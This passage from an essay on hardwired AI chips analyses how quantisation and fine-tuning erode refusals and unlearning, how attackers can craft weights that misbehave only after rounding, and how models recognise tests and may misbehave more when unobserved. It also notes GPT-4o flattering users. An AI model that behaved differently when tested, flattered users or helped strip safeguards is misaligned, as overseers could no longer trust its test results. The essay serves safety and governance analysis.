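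What a developer means by filtering also matters. Rathi and Radford list Llama 3 among the models whose developers used basic filtering, yet Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 70 per cent of the hazardous-biology questions in Che and colleagues' tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail. Beam's developers removed personal data and sexual content, and plan to add filters for individual harms in future models. A buyer of chips would need to know which subjects the developer filtered and how the model scored on them afterwards.

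Developers can filter training data only for dangers they have thought of. The developer of a single-purpose model could avoid this problem by training it only on text the task requires, but the model might then be too limited to hold a conversation.

### Testing the version that the chip will hold

Developers normally test a model at full precision, usually with 16 bits for each weight. A hardwired chip holds a more coarsely rounded copy, and HC1 uses 3 and 6 bits. Bajic mentioned the resulting loss of quality in his launch post but gave no results from safety tests. Studies of quantised models show that such tests are necessary.

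Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, can reverse unlearning. In one experiment in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), a model retained 13 per cent of the knowledge that the researchers had tried to remove, and about 89 per cent after quantisation. Unlearning may change each weight only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and the chip can store only multiples of 0.5, both values become 0.5. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) proposes choosing the rounding and the unlearning together, which preserved substantially more of the forgetting in its experiments.

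#### How rounding affects refusals

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often Llama 2 7B Chat complied with harmful instructions. At full precision, it complied 0.3 per cent of the time. They then rounded its weights to 4 bits using three methods that also fine-tune the model on a few examples to limit the loss of quality. Depending on the method, the model complied 17 to 42 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on ten harmless examples, and 71 to 85 per cent after fine-tuning on ten harmful ones. Its conversation quality hardly changed.

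Some of this damage probably came from the fine-tuning, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A company that converts a model for a chip could damage its safeguards, as could an intruder who slipped a few examples into the process. Chen and colleagues restored the refusals by adjusting the rounded weights that mattered most for safety. On a hardwired chip, the developer would have to do this before manufacture.

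Rounding a model's weights may make it less safe without lowering its scores on ordinary quality checks. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, compared 45 rounded versions of six models with the originals or the least rounded versions available. In nine of the 45, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while measured answer quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Only one of the six 3-bit versions was among the nine, so the number of bits was a poor guide to the risk.

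Kaya (2026) found in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that quantization can shift refusals in either direction. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 per cent of a set of jailbreak prompts, against 45 per cent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B was more likely than the original to continue a harmful answer that Kaya had started for it. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

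To find out whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, Kaya built further copies with the weights

W + aE

where W is an original weight matrix, E is the error that rounding introduces and a is a multiplier. Setting a = 1 gives the rounded model, and a = −1 gives a model with equal and opposite errors. As a rose from −1 to 2, Llama's compliance fell almost in a straight line, by about 7 percentage points for each unit. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average. The change in behaviour therefore depended on the particular errors, and a different 4-bit format left both models' behaviour unchanged.

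The studies disagree about milder rounding. Chen and colleagues found large increases in compliance even at 8 bits, while none of Kaya's 8-bit versions changed significantly. The fine-tuning in Chen's methods may explain part of the difference. Kaya tested only three small models, and both Kaya and Kadadekar used automatic judges for most of their results. None of the studies tested Taalas's own number format. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared methods in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* and found that the safest one at 4 bits varied, so Taalas can't simply choose one that is known to be safe.

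An attacker can also exploit rounding. Kaya cites Kazuki Egashira and others, who showed in 2024 that an attacker can construct weights that behave well at full precision and badly after rounding. If a developer used such weights, testing them at full precision would not reveal the problem.

#### What to test again

A chip may round the numbers in its KV cache, which stores the conversation, as well as the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-7B, with its weights unchanged, lost none of its refusals when the cache was stored at 8 bits, 5.9 per cent at 4 bits and 64.7 per cent at 3 bits. The researchers found no number of bits that was safe for all nine models they tested. Taalas has not said how coarsely HC1 rounds its KV cache.

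A safety test has to cover the exact rounded weights and everything else the chip rounds. It should repeat the tests of refusals, hazardous knowledge and unlearning, and include harmless requests to check whether the model refuses too much. Filters that read the model's internal signals also need retesting, because rounding changes those signals. Kaya recommends comparing each rounded version with its original on the same prompts. The comparison should use overall rates, since even 8-bit copies gave a different result on 3 to 10 per cent of individual prompts without becoming more or less safe overall.

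The designer can do most of this before manufacture. HC1's circuits are fully digital, according to Bajic, so a GPU should be able to reproduce their arithmetic. Outside testers would need the rounding method to do the same, and Taalas has not published it. They can send prompts to its online service, but only after the chip has been made. Moving the same model from Taalas's 3-bit format to the 4-bit format of its next generation would change the rounding errors, so the testing would have to start again.

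### What testing cannot rule out

A finished model that refuses all 10,000 harmful prompts in a test may still have a true failure rate above zero on such prompts. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 3/n, so 10,000 tests without a failure can show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails on less than about 0.03 per cent of such prompts. At Taalas's claimed speed, one HC1 could write about 4.9 million 300-token answers a day. If all the prompts were harmful and it failed at that rate, it could produce almost 1,500 harmful answers a day.

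Outside testers also keep finding prompts that developers missed, as they did with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Rathi and Radford note that easily found jailbreaks have bypassed even deployed filters.

#### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently while being tested. A model's ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5. Within each company's family, the newest model scored highest.

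This shows that the models can recognise tests, but not that they behave differently as a result. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, in which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes evidence that some do. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, the model remarked less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more.

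Other evidence points to a smaller effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 per cent between conditions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models changed their answers little, if at all. That experiment could not detect a model that recognised a test without writing so.

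Small models can also distinguish test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. A simple probe of each model's internal signals could separate the two kinds of prompt, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign of this distinction. A developer who reads only the answers of an 8-billion-weight model could therefore miss any effect it has. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

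*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that tests remain useful if developers limit their claims to what the tests support, and that audits do not replace monitoring after release. A chip in an offline device may have no such monitoring. Its developer would then have to rely on tests alone, and should make them resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

### Freezing only models whose worst behaviour is tolerable

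Tests can miss faults and nobody can repair frozen weights, so a developer could assume that every safeguard will eventually fail, and freeze a model only if the harm it could do without safeguards is tolerable. An undiscovered jailbreak would then matter much less.

Before manufacture, the developer can test whether a model lacks dangerous abilities by fine-tuning away a copy's refusals, training it on hazardous material, connecting it to search and other tools, and measuring what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues point out that several researchers regard resistance to many forms of tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This is a harsher test than most users could apply to a chip with no adapter slot, so a model that passes has a margin of safety. Testing with tools matters because the host's software can improve for years while the weights stay the same.

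Small and narrow models are the most likely to pass. A hearing aid that interprets speech doesn't need knowledge of virology, and a guard model only has to classify text. But being small does not make a model's refusals more reliable. In Kadadekar's tests, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the largest losses, more than 60 percentage points under both AWQ and GPTQ quantization. The argument for freezing small models therefore has to rest on what they are unable to do.

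Even a weak model can write scam letters or propaganda, and filtering its training data would not prevent this. A developer would have to judge whether the total harm from all the chips it planned to sell was acceptable. For HC1, the harm from fraud might be unacceptable even if the biological risk was acceptable.

#### Distillation

The strongest objection is that small models may not stay weak. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Falk suggests combining this with ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or +1. These would take up less space on a chip and replace multiplication with addition and subtraction. Rounding an existing model's weights this coarsely does it serious damage, but Falk writes that a model trained with ternary weights from the start comes remarkably close to one with precise weights. If so, models that fit on a chip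 could soon become useful.

Falk gives no test results for this, but Taalas also expects its next generation of chips to hold more than twice as many weights as HC1, which would make room for stronger models. A rule that let companies freeze any model below a fixed number of weights would therefore become less protective over time. A limit based on what the model can do after a determined attack would avoid this problem, but it would cost more to apply and people would have to agree on the tests.

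Distillation does not have to pass on everything the larger model knows. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and others, who trained new models to imitate one that had undergone unlearning. The new models performed like models that had never seen the unwanted material. A developer could use this method to pass on general skill while leaving out a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments tested only models of up to 500 million weights, with at most 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether the method works at the size of HC1's model.

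A distilled model with good general reasoning could still use a dangerous document in its prompt, so the developer would have to test it with such documents before manufacture. A frontier model would be much less likely to pass these tests than the old Llama model in HC1.

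## When is a frozen chip the safer way to give others access to AI?

A government whose companies lead in AI may want another state to have a useful model, for trade or diplomacy, without enabling it to use the model for weapons work. Ordinary chips make this difficult. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that GPUs can run any model, so the seller cannot control what they run. Dean Ball, the main staff author of a US executive order on exporting American AI, conceded that the US might help build data centres abroad that end up running Chinese models.

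Suppliers usually respond with limits and conditions. The US government's "Diffusion Rule" of January 2025 let companies from a middle tier of countries import more chips if they made verifiable security commitments and promised not to use the chips for human rights violations such as mass surveillance (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But a promise mainly restrains buyers who intend to keep it. In *AI baked into silicon*, Falk raises the idea of exporting hardwired chips. Suppliers of these chips would not have to rely on buyers' promises not to run other models on them.

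### Proposals for inference-only chips

Researchers who study international agreements on AI have proposed similar chips, called inference-only hardware, which would run finished models but be too inefficient to train new ones. The idea appears in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to be able to halt the most dangerous AI development. Jack Clark summarised the paper in issue 421 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

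Three of the measures Barnett and colleagues list resemble a hardwired chip. They judge that inference-only hardware would take significant effort to implement. They give a lower rating, for measures without even a working prototype, to "hardware-specific models", which run only on particular hardware, and to models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes. The main text does not mention building weights into a chip. For models that resist fine-tuning, it cites training methods such as TAR, which failed under some of the attacks that other researchers tried. Clark's summary adds that developers could distribute such models more widely, a purpose Barnett and colleagues do not state. A chip with no adapter slot would prevent fine-tuning in hardware, though only for the copy on the chip.

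*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inference-only chips would take one to four years to develop. It gives Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Etched's Sohu as examples of chips built mainly for inference. All of these load their weights, so they are not hardwired. Some could probably be adapted for training without much effort, so future chips would have to be deliberately designed to be bad at training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open research question which hardware properties best indicate whether a chip is suited to training or inference. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead suggests locking chips in inference mode unless somebody authorises training.

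These proposals are meant to stop states from training powerful new models, but stripping the safeguards from an existing model takes far less computing. For example, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval for those above 10²², and leave smaller ones unrestricted. States could keep running existing models on monitored chips, and access to AI infrastructure would be one reason for them to join.

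Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than one twenty-thousandth of the amount that would require approval. The treaty would also allow groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs outside monitored facilities. Lermen's group needed only one GPU to strip the safeguards from a model of this size. Somebody could fine-tune the model on one GPU and load the result onto an inference-only chip, which would run it as easily as the original, but they could not load it onto a hardwired chip with no slot.

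Hardwired chips would be less useful for preventing the training of new models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that inference is becoming central to advancing AI. Falk suggests that China could move everyday AI use onto hardwired chips and free its existing data centres for training, but doubts this would be worthwhile while new frontier models appear about every six months.

A capable frozen model could also help with research that an agreement forbids. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using classifiers to look for signs of such research in everything that AI chips process. Because inference needs relatively few chips, inspectors would have to cover nearly all the relevant ones to be confident of catching it. A supplier could reduce this problem by freezing only models that are too weak to do the research.

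### Chips that run only approved weights

A supplier could also sell programmable chips that run only weights the supplier has approved. Such a chip would check the supplier's signature on the weights as it loaded them, much as a hardwired chip could check a signed adapter. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), the source of the design with thousands of small security blocks that Ansari reviewed, suggests that future licences could permit computation only for specific model weights.

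A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes certificates for AI models, similar to those that websites use to prove that they encrypt visitors' data. Nobody can yet certify that a model is safe, so the certificate would show that nobody has altered the model since its developer released it. The post acknowledges that requiring certificates would stop researchers and hobbyists from running harmless fine-tuned models, and suggests requiring them only for models powerful enough to be dangerous.

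The chip would have to check the weights as well as the program that runs them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an international authority that approves particular uses, such as running Llama 70B on a certain type of server, and issues the code for them. A fine-tuned Llama 70B has the same number and arrangement of weights as the original, so the approved code could run it too. The supplier would also need to keep the weights off other hardware, where the recipient could fine-tune them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes doing this by encrypting the weights, an approach it calls "model locking".

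A recipient might accept such checks if they revealed little about its work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hypothetical data centres with no outside connection that release only short, verifiable statements of compliance. A state could use the same method to show that its chips were running an approved model without disclosing what it used the model for.

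### Six arrangements compared

The table compares six ways for a supplier to give another state a model. The ratings are judgements based on how each arrangement works, since nobody has tested all six against each other. The weights are assumed to be private except in the first row, and the recipient is assumed to own the chips except under network access.

| Arrangement | Resistance to fine-tuning | Ability to fix faults | Supplier's ability to revoke access | Recipient's independence |
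|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | None | Medium: the recipient can retrain the model or ignore the supplier's corrections | None | High |
| Access over a network | High, unless the supplier sells fine-tuning | High | High | Low |
| Programmable chips that run only approved weights | Medium: depends on the chip's checks | High, if the recipient installs corrections | High with expiring licences, otherwise low | Low with expiring licences, otherwise medium |
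| Hardwired chip, no slot | High | Low: filters and prompts only | None | Medium: runs without the supplier, but nobody can adapt it |
| Hardwired chip, open slot | Low to medium: harder while the weights are private | Medium: adapters can correct many habits | None | Medium to high |
| Hardwired chip, signed slot | Medium to high: depends on the signature check | Medium, if the recipient installs adapters | High with expiring licences, otherwise none | Low with expiring licences, otherwise medium |

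Network access suits the supplier best if it doesn't sell fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and others, who removed the protections from a private model through its developer's fine-tuning service. The supplier could stop such tampering by closing the service.

For a recipient that refuses to depend on a network, the closest alternative to a frozen chip is a chip that runs only approved weights and has no expiring licence. Both keep running if relations with the supplier break down. The approved-weights chip could also receive a corrected or entirely new model, so it would be the better choice if its checks were certain to work.

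The evidence on such checks is discouraging when the chip's owner is the attacker. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly broke SGX, a feature of Intel processors designed to isolate sensitive programs even from the computer's owner. The H100 has a comparable protected mode, but at the time of Ansari's review it did not work across several GPUs, which large models need. A commenter on the forum post reported an expert's view that Nvidia's version has probably had little testing, unlike the protections on Apple's phones, which have held up for years. Chips secure enough to withstand attacks by a state could also take a long time to become common. Ansari cites an estimate of four years for widespread deployment after development is finished.

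*AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module that would come closer to a hardwired chip's protection by removing general-purpose software, but the module would still need a way to load weights, which its owner could try to misuse. The ROM in a hardwired chip has no such mechanism, so its resistance to fine-tuning does not depend on keeping a key secret or writing a check without mistakes.

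However, no supplier can offer either arrangement for a leading model today. HC1 holds a small public model and has an adapter slot, and the approved-weights chips exist only as proposals and partial prototypes.

### The recipient's view

A state that buys a frozen chip with no slot gets a model that nobody abroad can switch off or alter. Recent changes in American policy give buyers reason to value this. President Trump scrapped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, four months after the Biden administration issued it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recounts how his administration has since relaxed controls on some advanced chips while putting a 25 per cent tariff on them, and how Congress has pushed for tighter controls. Chatham House advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control. Six weeks after it published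 that advice, the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline cut off customers around the world.

Many governance proposals, such as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would make recipients more dependent through expiring licences. In one scheme that Ansari reviews, a GPU whose licence expires drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Ansari thinks the main objection to such powers is political, because many states would not let a foreign authority disable their computers.

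*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that controls held by one company or country could reproduce the power inequalities they are meant to restrain. It recommends audited public logs of every licensing decision, rules that expire unless renewed, and seats for civil society organisations on the oversight body. A frozen chip with no slot and no licence needs none of these safeguards, because the supplier keeps no power over it after the sale.

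The supplier still has power before the sale, when it chooses the model's values and could plant a backdoor that the recipient has no practical way to find or remove. Open weights would let the recipient examine and retrain the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can also run open-weight models on their own devices and keep sensitive data to themselves, as they can with a frozen chip. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses how important it is for communities in developing regions to be able to adapt a model. With a frozen chip, the manufacturer would have to adapt it before making the masks, as in Falk's example of a model adapted to a country's language and culture.

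A frozen model also becomes outdated. If frontier models keep appearing every six months, a chip used for three years will end up about six generations behind. Falk thinks old chips would still be useful for routine administration and some health care, though not for commercial research at the frontier. In administration and health care, a model's faults might matter more than its age. If a model advising patients flattered them, as GPT-4o once flattered its users, the health service would have to buy new chips or accept any flattery that a new system prompt could not correct.

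A recipient that can download a good open model may therefore see little reason to accept a frozen one, except for its speed and low running cost. Suppliers may not need to freeze weak models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Freezing a highly capable model would not make it safe to hand over if a jailbreak alone could get it to help with a biological weapon.

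Freezing the weights matters most when fine-tuning could make a model much more dangerous than prompting could, as with a capable private model trained on filtered data.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model can show when freezing is worth its cost. Suppose a supplier has decided to let a recipient run a private model in its own data centre, and must choose between hardwired chips with no slot and ordinary GPUs. On the GPUs, the recipient could read and change the weights. The gain from freezing is the harm it prevents by keeping the safeguards in place:

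gain = p × H × (1 − a) × (1 − j)

Here p is the chance that the recipient would strip the safeguards if it could, and H is the harm this would cause over the chip's life if nobody could do the same damage another way. The variable a is the share of H that people could cause with other models anyway. If the weights are public, a is 1 and the gain is zero. The variable j is the share of the remaining harm that jailbreaks could cause without changing the weights.

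The loss is the harm from faults that stay uncorrected for longer:

loss = q × h × D

Here q is the chance that somebody finds a serious fault that only a change to the weights can fix, h is the harm the fault does each month, and D is the average number of extra months the fault lasts because the model is frozen. Freezing is safer if the gain exceeds the loss.

D depends on the recipient as well as the hardware. If the recipient would never install a correction on its GPUs, freezing the model does not delay the correction, and D is zero. A state that would strip a model's safeguards is also unlikely to install updates that strengthen them. So when the recipient is less trustworthy, a frozen chip tends to give more protection against tampering, and less is lost by not being able to update it.

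#### Two invented cases

The two cases below use the same model and differ only in the buyer. The numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

This calculation assumes that the chips last 36 months and that the buyer does not replace any. It also assumes that open-weight models catch up with the frozen one after 12 months, at the slow end of the estimates that Casper's group cited. If misuse is spread evenly over the chip's life, people could do two thirds of the harm with other models anyway. The fault is discovered after 12 months, and the supplier needs two more months to correct it. A buyer that installs the correction on GPUs avoids the fault for the remaining 22 months, but a buyer with frozen chips does not.

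| Quantity | Distrusted state | Trusted health service |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the buyer would strip the safeguards (p) | 30% | 2% |
| Harm from stripped safeguards (H) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that other models could cause anyway (a) | two thirds | two thirds |
| Share of the rest that jailbreaks could cause (j) | 40% | 40% |
| **Gain from freezing** | **60** | **4** |
| Chance of a serious fault (q) | 40% | 40% |
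| Harm from the fault each month (h) | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that the buyer would install a correction | 25% | 100% |
| Extra months the fault lasts (D) | 5.5 | 22 |
| **Loss from freezing** | **11** | **44** |

For the distrusted state, freezing prevents more than five times as much harm as it causes, but for the health service it prevents only an eleventh as much as it causes. Freezing would make sense only if the health service were at least 22 per cent likely to strip the safeguards, compared with 5.5 per cent for the distrusted state.

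The result for the distrusted state depends heavily on how strong jailbreaks are. If jailbreaks could cause 90 per cent of the remaining harm instead of 40, the gain would fall from 60 to 10, slightly less than the loss. The supplier would therefore need to test jailbreaks thoroughly before choosing frozen chips, and better jailbreaks might still appear after the sale. The gain would also shrink if open models improved faster. If they caught up after 6 months instead of 12, it would halve to 30, which is still well above the loss.

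#### Adding a signed slot

A signed slot would let the supplier correct some faults, but would give the recipient something to attack. Suppose adapters could fix three quarters of the serious faults, and a successful attack on the signature check would wipe out the whole gain from freezing. For the distrusted state, the slot would cut the loss from 11 units to 2.75, saving 8.25. Since the gain from freezing is 60 units, the slot would be worth adding only if the chance of a successful attack were below 8.25 ÷ 60, or about 14 per cent.

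For the health service, the slot would cut the loss from 44 to 11, which is still more than the gain of 4. GPUs would remain the better choice for a trusted buyer unless the frozen chip's speed and cost made up for the difference.

#### Who bears the harm

The calculation adds up harm to everybody, but the two kinds of harm fall on different people. Removing safeguards could harm people anywhere, including in the supplier's own country. Uncorrected faults mostly harm the recipient's citizens, such as patients who get bad advice. A supplier that considered only its own interests would therefore freeze weights too often, while a recipient that did the same would prefer weights it could change.

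The supplier may therefore have to offer the recipient something in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that sharing AI technology could attract states that are not leading its development, and might also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. A supplier of frozen chips could offer a low price and replacements at fixed intervals, and could let people the recipient trusts test the model before it goes to the factory. The replacements would shorten the time that faults last, but would make the recipient depend on the supplier again.
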